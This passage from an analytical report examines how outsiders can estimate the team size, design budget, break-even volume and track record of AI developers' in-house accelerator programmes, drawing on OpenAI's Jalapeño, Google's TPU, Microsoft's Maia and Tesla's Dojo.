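| OpenAI | October 2024 | About 20 | Seipel, citing Reuters | Chip engineers |
| OpenAI | February 2025 | 40 | Reuters, in The Edge Malaysia | Ho's in-house team |
| OpenAI | Average over development, published September 2026 | Under 100 | Infobae and Xataka | Jalapeño's team, perhaps without software staff |
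| Google and Amazon | February 2025 | No count, but OpenAI would need hundreds of hires to match them | Reuters, in The Edge Malaysia | Whole chip programmes |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | 15, unconfirmed | Press figure | Unclear |

The table gives no firm ratio between OpenAI and Google, because "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. An assessor also cannot compare Microsoft, Meta or a Chinese developer such as Huawei with them without a count of the people who work only on accelerators. The size of a whole chip division is a poor substitute, because Huawei's HiSilicon also designs phone processors, and Amazon's Annapurna Labs also designs general-purpose processors and networking hardware. A total for either unit would make its accelerator team look far larger than it is.

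### Does AI break the link between headcount and output?

OpenAI credits its own models with much of the speed of the chip's development. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI let the team explore more versions of a circuit and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. If a few dozen engineers with AI can now do the work of several hundred, outsiders can infer very little from a team's size.

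The gains were uneven across the six jobs. OpenAI's engineers wrote parts of the chip with XLS, an open-source tool from Google that converts hardware descriptions written much like ordinary software into Verilog, a standard language for circuits. Chris Leary of OpenAI, quoted by Xataka, says AI was much better at work that looked like software, as XLS code does. Physical design still depended heavily on Broadcom and on human engineers. Ho adds that OpenAI isn't claiming that anyone could build a leading accelerator with only Codex, its coding agent.

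AI may have saved the most labour in writing software for the finished chip. OpenAI reports that its models took about 40 hours to raise the speed of one test of the attention mechanism, a core step in language models, from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit. That gain is nearly 290-fold mostly because the first version barely used the chip, so a comparison with human experts is more useful. For selected parts of an open model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code that experts had written. Within two months, the team also got three models running at high speed that it had not originally planned to support.

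Outsiders have checked only some of this. Shan and colleagues saw the chip run in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that its answers on a set of maths problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia chips, so the small team produced a working accelerator. Nobody can say how many people the chip would have needed without AI, because no other team built it unaided. Shan and colleagues take the speed as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an exceptionally strong team. Any of these could explain part of the speed, as could circuits that Broadcom had already developed for other customers.

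The two invented developers show how easily an outsider can mistake outsourcing for automation. Suppose AI halves the labour in logic design, verification and software but saves nothing elsewhere. The developer that keeps every job in-house goes from 300 engineers to 200, a cut of a third. The developer with a partner goes from 180 to about 103, a cut of 43%, because a larger share of its staff do the jobs that AI speeds up. That last team is almost two thirds smaller than the original 300. The partner accounts for 120 of the difference and AI for about 77, but an outsider who compared only the two totals might credit AI with all of it.

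OpenAI's work with AMD offers a little more evidence, since it involves another company's chip. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports OpenAI's claim that its models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, and fitted about a year's conventional design work into less than five months. The 14% is a best case, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models it used. The chip isn't on sale, so outsiders can't measure it. OpenAI holds warrants on AMD's stock, so neither company is a neutral judge.

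OpenAI's account of the same work, published in November 2026, also describes tests on processor cores with open designs. According to Tom's Hardware, models had to make two small cores faster and scored zero if the result didn't work or took up more than 16 times the original area. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best. Models also did better when redesigning a core from its specification than when trying to improve existing code. This suggests that AI might help a newcomer with no old designs to protect, though results from small processor cores may not apply to an accelerator the size of Jalapeño.

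A start-up called Verkor.io has gone furthest in removing people from chip design. A summary on daily.dev of an article in *IEEE Spectrum* describes its VerCore as a complete processor core that an AI agent designed on its own, with performance comparable to an Intel Celeron from about 2011. Verkor.io has tested the core only in simulation and has not had it manufactured. Its team says the agent sometimes tries approaches to debugging that a human engineer would avoid, and that the computing power required rises faster than the complexity of the design. The team estimates that a production-ready design of even this modest processor would still take five to ten experts.

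Anthropic has offered outsiders less to check. It told prospective shareholders about Claude's skill at chip design before outsiders had an Anthropic chip to examine. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* describes a company still finding out how much its models can help it design its own chips.

AI has probably weakened, but not eliminated, the link between a chip team's headcount and its output. An assessor should now expect more from 50 engineers than before, especially in logic design and software. But the evidence doesn't support a lower estimate of the developer's reliance on its design partner, because AI has helped least with the work that partners do. OpenAI is working with Synopsys to train a model that uses chip-design tools. If such a model became good at physical design, a developer might need Broadcom less, but it would then depend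 more on Synopsys.

### Estimating a headcount from outside

**Job advertisements** show which staff a developer wants to add, which can differ a lot from the staff it has. One advertisement may lead to five hires or to none, and some vacancies only replace people who have left. Advertisements are better evidence of which jobs the developer plans to keep in-house. A series of them for physical-design engineers would suggest that it wants to rely less on its partner.

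The wording of chip-related job advertisements also matters, because a simple count of vacancies doesn't show whether the people hired will work on the developer's own chip. SiliconANGLE describes an Anthropic advertisement for someone to build simulations in which Claude can learn to test new chip designs. The advertisement emphasises formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design's behaviour across all possible inputs. The person hired might work on Anthropic's own chip, or might mainly improve a Claude skill that Anthropic can sell to other chip companies.

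**Professional profiles** come closer to a count of actual staff, but not everyone has one, and AI companies often give engineers vague titles such as "member of technical staff". An assessor can correct for this if a reliable headcount exists for some earlier date:

Estimated team = profiles found now ÷ (profiles found earlier ÷ known team size then)

If a search found 30 profiles when the team had 40 members, it found 75% of the team. If the same search later found 60 profiles, the estimated team size would be 80. The method fails if the company starts asking staff not to disclose their work, or if new recruits are more or less likely than the first ones to post their jobs online. The search can also count people who work on data centres or robots, because both groups often describe their field as hardware.

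Patent applications are published too late to help much in judging a young chip programme. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, while OpenAI went from its first hires to tape-out in about 16 months. Even an application filed on the team's first day would probably have become public only after the design had gone to the foundry. Architects and logic designers are also overrepresented among named inventors, and a company that prefers secrecy may file very little. Patents are more useful for judging an established team, because they show which parts of the chip its engineers have worked on for years.

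**Author and speaker lists** give a minimum team size. Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Leary presented Jalapeño at Hot Chips, but the team had dozens more people. Long author lists on papers can instead overstate the team's size, since they may include researchers who helped briefly, former employees or staff of the design partner.

**Press leaks** produced the best early figures for OpenAI, but they went out of date quickly. The reported team size doubled from 20 engineers to 40 in less than four months, so anyone still using the older figure in February 2025 would have been off by half. Sources may also have reasons to make a team sound bigger or smaller, for example if the company is negotiating with Nvidia. One leak can also look like several when different outlets carry the same agency's reporting. Fortune published the October figure and The Edge Malaysia the February one, but both came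 from Reuters.

The most defensible estimate of a chip team's size is a range. The low end is the number of people an assessor has found in profiles, patents and talks, after removing duplicates and anyone who has left. A recent leak or company statement may give the high end if it counts the same jobs. If an assessor finds 35 people working on logic and verification and a newspaper reports 60 "chip staff", both figures may be right, because the 60 may include people in other jobs.

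### What a small, growing or large team supports

A developer with a chip team of a few dozen people needs a design partner, and will probably keep needing one for at least its first chip. If the team is new, its first samples are likely to be more than a year away, and the developer will keep buying from Nvidia much as before. OpenAI's experience shows that a team this small can still make a competitive chip and be more than a bargaining tool.

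A chip team's rapid growth is better evidence of commitment than its size at any one date, because the company keeps spending money on a project it could still cancel cheaply. The people it hires show which supplier it may come to need less. Compiler and kernel engineers help move work away from Nvidia's chips, while physical-design and packaging engineers could replace some of what Broadcom does. A halt in growth has become weaker evidence that a team is in trouble, because the team may instead be getting more done with AI.

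A team of several hundred could develop more than one chip at a time and cover both training and inference. But size doesn't guarantee good results. Reuters reported in 2025 that Microsoft and Meta had struggled to produce satisfactory chips despite years of effort. A developer can also have several generations in progress without a large team. OpenAI says its second-generation chip is deep in development and its third is taking shape.

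A large team doesn't necessarily make a developer independent of a design partner. Google has one and still uses Broadcom. Hiring more designers also doesn't reduce a developer's need for a foundry or for memory. SiliconANGLE relays a report that Anthropic may have Samsung manufacture its chip. If it does, the contract will change Anthropic's reliance on TSMC more than hiring several hundred extra engineers could.

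## What a chip budget shows

Salaries are only part of what a developer spends on a chip. Some of the money buys a design and some buys finished chips, and an outsider who confuses the two will misjudge how close the developer is to replacing a supplier.

### Four kinds of spending

| Spending | What it pays for | Press or analyst estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Chip designers, partner's fees, licensed circuits, design tools | Most of $500 million for one version of an ambitious chip |
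| Tape-out | The plates that print the circuits, and a first batch of chips | Tens of millions of dollars per attempt |
| Software and peripherals | Compilers, kernels, supporting hardware | Up to another $500 million |
| Volume production | Wafers, memory, packaging and the partner's margin | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars per chip |

The one-off design cost consists of engineering, tape-out and software, and is the same whether the developer makes a thousand chips or a million. The table's estimates of it come from the February 2025 Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia, which cites unnamed industry sources. Reuters again gave a figure of roughly half a billion dollars in August 2026, in The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*. It again cited industry sources, possibly the same ones, so the later report adds little evidence.

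The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Without software, the figure is $411 million. Reuters' $500 million excludes most software, so the two estimates are closer than the totals suggest. Jalapeño uses an older 3-nanometre process, for which IBS estimated a design cost of up to $590 million in 2022, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*.

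These figures are probably too high for most developers. IBS assumes a company that has no existing designs and develops everything itself, without AI design tools. Its estimates also tend to fall as a process matures. It put a 5-nanometre chip at $542 million in 2018 and $416 million by 2022. Semiconductor Engineering shows a steeper fall for the 14- and 16-nanometre generation, from about $310 million to $106 million, and calculates that a similar reduction would put a 5-nanometre chip at around $280 million. It concludes that no chip has cost as much as the published numbers, but that the numbers are of the right order of magnitude.

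Innovium, a start-up that made chips for network switches, had raised $402 million and still had $145 million in cash when Marvell bought it in 2021, according to Semiconductor Engineering. By then it had spent about $257 million of investors' money, plus any sales revenue, and had reached its third generation of chips. AI accelerators probably need much more software than switch chips, so Innovium's spending is closer to a lower bound on the cost of developing them.

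The size of OpenAI's team allows another rough check. If 100 people each cost $1 million a year, an assumed but generous figure, 20 months of work would cost about $167 million. Broadcom's fees, licences and tape-outs would add to that, and the revised version of Jalapeño probably added at least part of the cost of a second tape-out. OpenAI hasn't published a total, but between $300 million and $1 billion seems plausible for a first chip of this kind.

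Nvidia spends far more on chip design than a developer making its own chips, but it also makes far more chips. Nvidia's chief executive has put the company's spending on its modern chip designs above $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be little more than $2,000 per chip if spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units that Epoch AI assumes in a cost model. A developer that spent $1 billion on a design and made 50,000 chips would have to recover $20,000 on each.

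### The break-even volume

Whether a developer can recover its design cost depends on how many chips it makes and how well they work. Suppose it needs as much computing power as N merchant chips provide. It can buy them for N × the merchant price. If its own chip does only a fraction r of a merchant chip's work, it needs N ÷ r of its own, and must also pay the one-off cost. The two options cost the same when:

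N = one-off cost ÷ (merchant price − in-house unit cost ÷ r)

N is measured in merchant-equivalents, and dividing it by r gives the number of in-house chips. The table's illustrative figures are a one-off cost of $1 billion, a merchant price of $35,000 and an in-house unit cost of $15,000.

| Relative performance (r) | Saving per merchant-equivalent | Break-even in merchant-equivalents | Break-even in in-house chips |
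|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.75 | $15,000 | About 67,000 | About 89,000 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.43 | About zero | Never | Never |

Halving the performance multiplies the number of chips required by eight, while halving the one-off cost only halves that number. An error in a press estimate of the design budget therefore matters less than an error about the chip's performance, which outsiders usually can't check until the chip is running.

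The illustrative prices have some basis. Nvidia's chief executive put a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, though he later said prices would vary because the company sells whole systems. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates what one Blackwell chip costs to make, and that figure implies that Nvidia keeps around 80% of the price. The assumed $15,000 is $8,600 above the same figure, which leaves room for a design partner's margin and more expensive memory.

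Nvidia can also respond by cutting its price. If it charged $30,000, an in-house chip with half the performance would never break even. But the design might still have been worth paying for, because the developer would save money on every Nvidia chip it kept buying. A 6% discount on 500,000 chips at $35,000 comes to $1.05 billion, enough to cover the one-off cost.

A developer also has to break even on each generation of chip separately. If each of OpenAI's planned chips costs $1 billion to develop, the company has to make enough of the first to recover that cost before a newer one replaces it.

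### Costs that an in-house design leaves in place

A developer that designs its own chip can avoid the merchant's margin, but it still pays for memory, manufacturing and packaging. Epoch AI estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their AI chips. Memory rose from 52% of that spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, with a range of 54% to 73% if all component prices vary at once. Packaging took about 15%, and the processor itself only about 13%. These shares cover merchant and in-house chips together.

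More expensive memory reduces the saving from an in-house chip more when the chip is weaker. If memory added $5,000 to the cost of each chip in the example and Nvidia passed it on in full, the merchant price would be $40,000 and the in-house cost $20,000. An in-house chip with equal performance would still save $20,000. At half the performance, the developer would need two chips, costing $40,000 in total, to replace one merchant chip, and would save nothing.

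Manufacturing faults also raise the cost of each chip. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of Nvidia's B200 packages pass their tests, and that the processors and memory in a failed package are lost. At 65%, $2,900 of memory per package becomes about $4,500 per working chip. An in-house programme faces the same risk, though an experienced partner may reduce it.

Servers, networking and buildings are another large cost. As a rough rule, they cost half as much as the accelerator, or $17,500 for the $35,000 merchant chip. If an in-house chip needs the same equipment, the merchant chip costs $52,500 installed and the in-house chip $32,500. At equal performance, the developer still saves $20,000 per chip, but that is 38% of the total cost rather than 57%. At half the performance, the developer needs two in-house chips, which cost $65,000 installed, so it loses money however many it makes.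 The 400,000-chip break-even in the table therefore holds only if slower chips also need much less equipment and space. Jalapeño's low power draw would help with that.

### A scenario for new entrants

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), the source of that rule for servers, applies similar reasoning to a company that designs its own accelerator and builds a new data centre for it. Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, estimates that such a company could make a chip comparable to Nvidia's Rubin for $42,000 to $50,000, compared with $58,000 to $78,000 for one bought from a supplier. The in-house figure includes a one-off cost of several hundred million dollars, spread over 100,000 chips. Memory makes up 45% to 50% of the bill of materials, and he expects small buyers to pay more for it than large ones and to receive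 it later.

He also expects in-house chips to have weaker software. The speed of generating text depends mostly on how fast a chip can read from memory, and he assumes that first-generation in-house chips reach 45% to 55% of their memory's theoretical speed, compared with 60% for merchant chips. If both kinds of chip have equally fast memory, r is between 0.75 and 0.92.

These prices can go into the break-even formula. Subtracting $5,000 per chip for the one-off cost (assuming $500 million spread over 100,000 chips) leaves an in-house unit cost of about $41,000 at the middle of his range. With a merchant price of $68,000 and r at 0.75, the developer breaks even at 50,000 of its own chips. At his lowest merchant price of $58,000, it needs 200,000. At the middle price, the in-house chip must reach at least 60% of merchant performance, up from 43% in the earlier example, because the merchant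 chip is more expensive and the merchant's margin is a smaller share of its price.

Matsuoka's own comparison uses dollars per petabyte of data read from memory, including power and operating costs. With the execution he expects, an in-house chip costs about $0.082, which he calls approximate parity with merchant chips. This assumes a Rubin chip costs $58,000 in 2028. At his 2027 price of $72,000, his formula gives about $0.10 for Rubin, so the in-house chip would be around a fifth cheaper that year. Older chips that are already paid for cost much less, at $0.022 to $0.037. A new entrant can therefore beat Nvidia on price and still have higher costs than a rival with a fleet of these older chips.

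He gives the entrant a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of loss. Success means a return above the cost of capital and computing at least 15% cheaper than new merchant chips provide. These are his subjective judgements, not outputs of the model, and he gives wide ranges around them, such as 35% to 55% for loss. He puts the chance of success at 65% if demand for AI keeps growing fast and at 2% if the market crashes. He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to help develop the quantitative models and OpenAI's ChatGPT to comment on drafts, and that both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

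The odds don't apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have a guaranteed internal workload, which Matsuoka says improves an entrant's prospects. He thinks such a workload, combined with secure memory supplies and delivery in 2027, could raise the chance of success to 45% or 50%. For an entrant without a plan for memory, he puts the chance of loss above 60%, however good the chip is. An assessor should therefore give a memory contract more weight than another $100 million of design spending.

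Jalapeño also performs better than he assumes for a first-generation chip. Shan and colleagues find that it produces almost as many tokens (pieces of text) per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin systems, even though only the Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a chip drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them together. They expect Jalapeño to improve once OpenAI adds the technique. But these are again OpenAI's own numbers, and they come from short, simple exchanges instead of the long tasks that agents carry out. Shan and colleagues attribute part of the saving to Broadcom's margins, which are lower than Nvidia's but still high. According to HotHardware, Broadcom's chief executive has claimed a larger advantage, with inference costing half as much as on a typical AI graphics chip, but his company sells Jalapeño.

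### Design budgets and production orders

Designing a chip costs far less than making it in large numbers, so a design budget is a poor guide to how many a developer will make. A developer might spend $500 million designing a chip to gain leverage with Nvidia, to learn how to design the next one, or to replace most of its merchant chips. Its production orders would be very different in each case.

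The $10 billion of orders often cited as being for OpenAI's first chips probably came from Anthropic. In September 2025 Broadcom announced large production orders from an unnamed customer. *OpenAI to Build its Own AI Chip with Broadcom*, in Outlook Business, recounts that market watchers linked them to OpenAI. Broadcom later said the $10 billion customer was Anthropic, which was buying systems built on Google's TPUs. The order was 10 to 20 times the cost of designing a chip, but none of the chips were Anthropic's own design. An assessor has to establish whose design an order is for before counting it as evidence of an in-house programme.

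In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion in financing for OpenAI's chip, according to The Business Times' *Broadcom plans US$50 billion financing for OpenAI chips, WSJ says*. Al Bayan's *«برودكوم» تبحث تمويلاً يتجاوز 50 مليار دولار لرقائق «أوبن إيه آي»* adds that Bloomberg's sources put the debt closer to $30 billion and said no formal financing process had begun. A $1 billion design budget would be about 3% of $30 billion. If a tenth of the $30 billion went to chips at the illustrative price of $15,000 each, OpenAI could buy 200,000, four times the break-even volume at equal performance.

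However, the money wasn't yet committed. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom, Oracle And SpaceX Tap Private Credit For AI Hardware* describes early talks about a package that could pay for several gigawatts of chips and might close before the end of the year. OpenAI and Broadcom had announced a much larger plan a year before, for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Such plans can stall, as a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI did in early 2026, according to Matsuoka.

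Binding production orders are much better evidence than research spending, because a developer that only wants a bargaining tool has no reason to place them. The most informative contracts include a minimum purchase and a penalty for cancelling, and reserve memory and packaging for the same chips. Even under such contracts, the chips may take a long time to arrive. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño's production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output coming near its end.

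A large order for in-house chips probably means fewer purchases from Nvidia, but much of the money still goes to other suppliers. If the chips matched the average in Epoch AI's estimates, memory makers would receive about $630 million of every $1 billion spent on components.

### How contracts blur the figure

**Design-partner fees** can appear in either the design budget or the price of each chip. Suppose Broadcom offers a developer two contracts, one with a fee of $300 million and a price of $12,000 per chip, and the other with a fee of $100 million and a price of $14,000 per chip. At 100,000 chips, both cost $1.5 billion, but an outsider who saw only the fees would think one programme three times as ambitious. A developer that chooses the higher fee does show more confidence in high volumes, since that contract is cheaper only above 100,000 chips.

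**Prepayments** make a programme look further along than it is, because a developer may pay a supplier to reserve memory or packaging before it has a working chip. If it prepays $2 billion of a $10 billion order, the total is still $10 billion, but an outsider adding up press reports could easily get $12 billion. It also matters whether the developer can get the money back, or use the reserved capacity for another chip, if the design fails.

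**Supplier financing** makes it unclear who is taking the risk. In June 2026, Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, starting with $35 billion. According to an investor column on finanzen.at, the platform could finance up to $92 billion of purchases for OpenAI and Anthropic, including $42 billion of debt for Anthropic that Broadcom would partly guarantee. When a supplier guarantees a customer's loan, a large order is partly evidence of the supplier's willingness to back the debt. The guarantee also ties the developer more closely to its design partner, which would then be involved in the chip's design, production and financing.

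**A developer's own computing** may not appear in the chip budget. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Frank Schirrmeister of the chip-technology firm Arteris as saying that AI design tools shift spending from people to computing, because engineers can explore many more versions of a design. If OpenAI's research budget covered the computing that its models used on Jalapeño, the chip would look cheaper than it was.

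### What a given budget rules out

The estimates above support rough ranges for the one-off cost of a large accelerator on a recent process. These ranges cover the full amount, including anything a design partner pays upfront and recovers later through the price of each chip.

| One-off budget | What it rules out | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 million | Finishing a large accelerator | A first team, architecture studies, perhaps a small test chip |
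| $150–300 million | Several large chips at once | One chip that reuses many of a partner's circuits |
| $500 million to $1 billion | A range of designs like Nvidia's | One ambitious chip and its software |
| Several billion dollars over some years | Very little on grounds of cost | A succession of chips for both training and inference |

A low budget is therefore more informative than a high one. A developer that has spent only $30 million in total can't be close to mass-producing a large accelerator, even if its executives say otherwise, but one that has spent $1 billion might make a million chips or none.

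The biggest developers, though, can afford almost any of these budgets. A $1 billion design programme would add less than 1% to Anthropic's $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom. If a company of this size has a small chip budget, that is probably because it has only just started, can't find enough engineers or doesn't much want its own chip.

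## What a programme's history shows

A developer's budget and headcount help an outsider judge whether it can build a first chip. They help much less in judging whether its own chips will ever replace most of the chips it buys, because that takes several generations. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla have designed accelerators for long enough to serve as a reference class, a set of similar past cases for estimating how a new one will turn out.

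### Six older programmes

The table compares these five companies with Alibaba of China. The start years for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are approximate because they come from Philpot and San Miguel's *The AI ASIC Market, Part 1*, an industry report written partly for Bitcoin miners. A dash means only that the sources used for the table report nothing, so a chip that a company cancelled in secret would also get a dash.

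| Programme | Began | Generations | Delays and cancellations | Acquisitions and departures | Main work | Outside users | In-house share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2013 | Eight, the first deployed in 2015 | — | Ex-staff lead OpenAI's chip team | Training and inference | Renters since 2018, buyers since 2026 | About three quarters |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2015 | Third Trainium | — | Bought Annapurna Labs | Training and inference | Anthropic, OpenAI | Under half, but rising |
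| Microsoft Maia | 2019 | Two deployed, third due in 2027 | Second at least six months late | Some teams lost up to 20% of staff | Inference | Talks with Anthropic | Probably 5% or less |
| Meta MTIA | — | Second | Years of unsatisfactory chips | — | Ranking adverts and posts | None | Small, unknown |
| Tesla Dojo | — | Dojo 2 never reached scale | Closed in 2025, restarted in 2026 | Three leaders and about 20 engineers left | Training | — | Near zero for training |
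| Alibaba | Between 2016 and 2019 | — | — | — | Inference at first | — | No estimate |

### How Google came to rely mostly on its own chips

Google knew what it needed a TPU for before it had one. *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), the company's own account, describes a calculation its engineers made just over a decade earlier. If hundreds of millions of people spoke to Google for three minutes a day, recognising their speech would take about as much computing power as the company had in all its data centres. The engineers looked at the products on the market and found none that could handle the load. Google deployed its first TPU in 2015. It had expected to make fewer than 10,000 but made more than 100,000, because the advertising and search teams wanted them too.

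Google had captive demand for its chip, meaning work that a company has to do anyway and can move to its own chip without winning a customer. That demand let Google spread the design cost over more than ten times as many chips as it had planned.

Google began its second TPU before it had seen how the first performed. In late 2014, while the first was still at the foundry, its engineers realised that training had become the bottleneck. By 2017 they had deployed TPU v2, a system of 256 linked chips that could train models. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the time needed to design, make and deploy an accelerator at two to three years. A company that wants a new one every year or two therefore has to work on at least two designs at once. OpenAI says its second and third chips are in progress, which would fit this pattern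 if true.

Between 2017 and 2025 Google built five generations of TPU for training, and the peak performance of its largest linked system rose about 3,600-fold. The basic layout hardly changed, and each TPU still has two large cores built around grids of multipliers. But the models running on the chips changed almost completely. In 2016, simple networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of the workload. By 2026, 74% consisted of Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which researchers first described in 2017. The chips could still run the new models partly because their designers had left room for change. Norman Jouppi told Gartenberg that the team gave up the last 10% to 20% of possible optimisation so that the chip wouldn't be obsolete within a year.

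A stable layout also lets engineers reuse software. Every training TPU since v2 has used XLA, the compiler that turns a model into instructions for the chip, although the programming tools above it have changed. Jouppi and colleagues, who all work for Google, add that the company can tune its models for a new TPU before its release, whereas outside users of a merchant chip can't start until it is on sale. The difference is probably smaller for Nvidia's largest customers, since Epoch AI thinks they may get new chips early. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres, and about 93% of the running time went to useful work.

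Google also kept some of the people who knew the first chip. Three of the four names on the 2026 paper, Jouppi, Cliff Young and David Patterson, also appear on *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which described the original TPU. Andy Swing, also named on the 2017 paper, was still a principal engineer on Google's machine-learning hardware in 2024. Some senior engineers have therefore seen every generation of the chip, though four of the more than 70 people named on the 2017 paper are too few to calculate a retention rate.

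Despite this experience, Google still uses design partners. Broadcom has turned its architecture into manufacturable chips since the programme began, according to Surf Wiki, which is a copy of Wikipedia and so weak evidence for the early years. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports that Broadcom again worked on the training chip for the eighth generation, but that MediaTek of Taiwan was said to be leading on the inference chip and Google was reportedly negotiating with Marvell about further versions. After 13 years Google can make partners compete for its work, which a newcomer with one partner can't do. Google was also among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers.

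### Why Microsoft fell behind

Microsoft began about six years after Google. It launched its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Microsoft unveils first in-house AI and cloud chips*. Rani Borkar, the executive in charge and a 27-year veteran of Intel, said Microsoft would deploy its new chips the following year. But according to Jacobs, in *Microsoft's custom AI chip hits delays, giving Nvidia more runway*, Microsoft had designed Maia 100 before the surge in large language models and used it for little beyond internal testing.

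Its successor, code-named Braga, ran at least six months late. Jacobs, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI asked for new features late in development and that the changes made the chip unstable in simulation. The programme was also short of staff, and pressure to meet deadlines drove more people away, up to a fifth of some teams. Braga is apparently the chip Microsoft introduced as Maia 200 in January 2026. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Hits Highest Level This Year* adds that early tests had fallen short of internal performance targets. By August 2026, Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of Maia 200s and installed them in two data centres. wallstreet-online's *Microsoft greift Nvidia an* (2026) reports that Microsoft had also simplified its designs and rearranged its schedule up to 2028.

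These three articles relay reporting by The Information, so most of what outsiders know about the delay comes from one newsroom's unnamed sources. The launch dates alone would have given an outsider no reason to think Microsoft was late. Microsoft took 26 months to get from Maia 100 to Maia 200, while Google took about three years between its third and fourth TPUs.

Microsoft had both the money and the demand for its own chips. It runs OpenAI's models for customers of its Azure cloud service, and its chief executive complained in a 2022 email that the company was "a very thin layer on top of Nvidia". But a chip programme that serves another company's models is more exposed to late changes. OpenAI designed the models that mattered most to Microsoft, so Microsoft's chip designers had to respond to OpenAI's requests, while Google's could plan around their own colleagues' models.

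Software may also have held Maia back. When Microsoft announced Maia 200, Guthrie's *Maia 200* invited outside developers to try a preview of the chip's programming kit, which included a compiler, support for the widely used PyTorch framework and a simulator. By then, Google had been reusing its XLA compiler for almost nine years. Having an experienced design partner didn't prevent Maia's delays. Philpot and San Miguel name Marvell as the partner for both Maia and Amazon's Trainium, which reached large volumes much sooner.

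Maia's share of Microsoft's computing power must still be small. Epoch AI puts xAI's two large data centres at about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a seventh of Microsoft's total. Microsoft, the largest owner of Nvidia chips on Epoch's figures, therefore had about 3.9 million. If Microsoft has made 50,000 Maia 200s and each equals one of Google's TPUv7s, together they provide 115,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the total. With 90,000 chips, the share would be about 5%. Both shares are probably too high, because Microsoft has bought more Nvidia chips since the end of 2025.

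Microsoft now plans to deploy far more of its own chips. Nellis and Cherney report in *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* that it may deploy more than a million of its third-generation chip, Maia 300, in 2027. A rack of 96 draws about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip, so two gigawatts would power about 1.15 million chips. The Information had reported talks with TSMC about capacity for just over 300,000 chips, which would draw only about half a gigawatt. A Microsoft manager said such figures "don't reflect the scale of our program", according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026), but the company has not published a firm order.

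If Microsoft carries out the plan, it will depend less on Nvidia for inference but just as much on memory makers. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain* reports that each Maia 300 carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A million chips would therefore need eight million stacks. Nvidia hardware still handles most of the work for Microsoft's Copilot assistants. For training, Microsoft works with Nvidia and AMD, according to a Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (2026).

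### Departures, cancellations and acquisitions

Tesla designed Dojo to train its self-driving software on video from its cars. dientuungdung.vn's *Elon Musk 'khai tử' dự án siêu máy tính Dojo*, which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the people the project lost. Jim Keller, the first head of Tesla's chip development, left in 2018. His successor, Ganesh Venkataramanan, left in 2023 and helped found the start-up DensityAI, which about 20 Dojo employees then joined. Tesla shut Dojo down in August 2025, as the next leader, Peter Bannon, was leaving. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company shouldn't divide its resources between two kinds of chip.

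Musk gave no warning in his earlier statements. In June 2025 he said that Dojo 3 would be great, and in late July he said that Dojo 2 would operate at scale in 2026. Tesla's growing purchases of Nvidia chips were a better guide.

A leader's departure would have been a poor guide to when the programme would close, since Keller left seven years before it did and Venkataramanan two years before. It is a more serious sign when a group of engineers leaves for the same start-up, because they take with them a shared understanding of the design that a company can't replace by hiring one new manager. Outsiders can sometimes see such a move in professional profiles before anyone reports it.

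*Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Musk revived the project five months after its closure, now with the aim of computing in space. The revived programme has kept losing people. *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Shishuang Sun, a senior director of AI hardware who had worked on Dojo, also left for DensityAI in August 2026.

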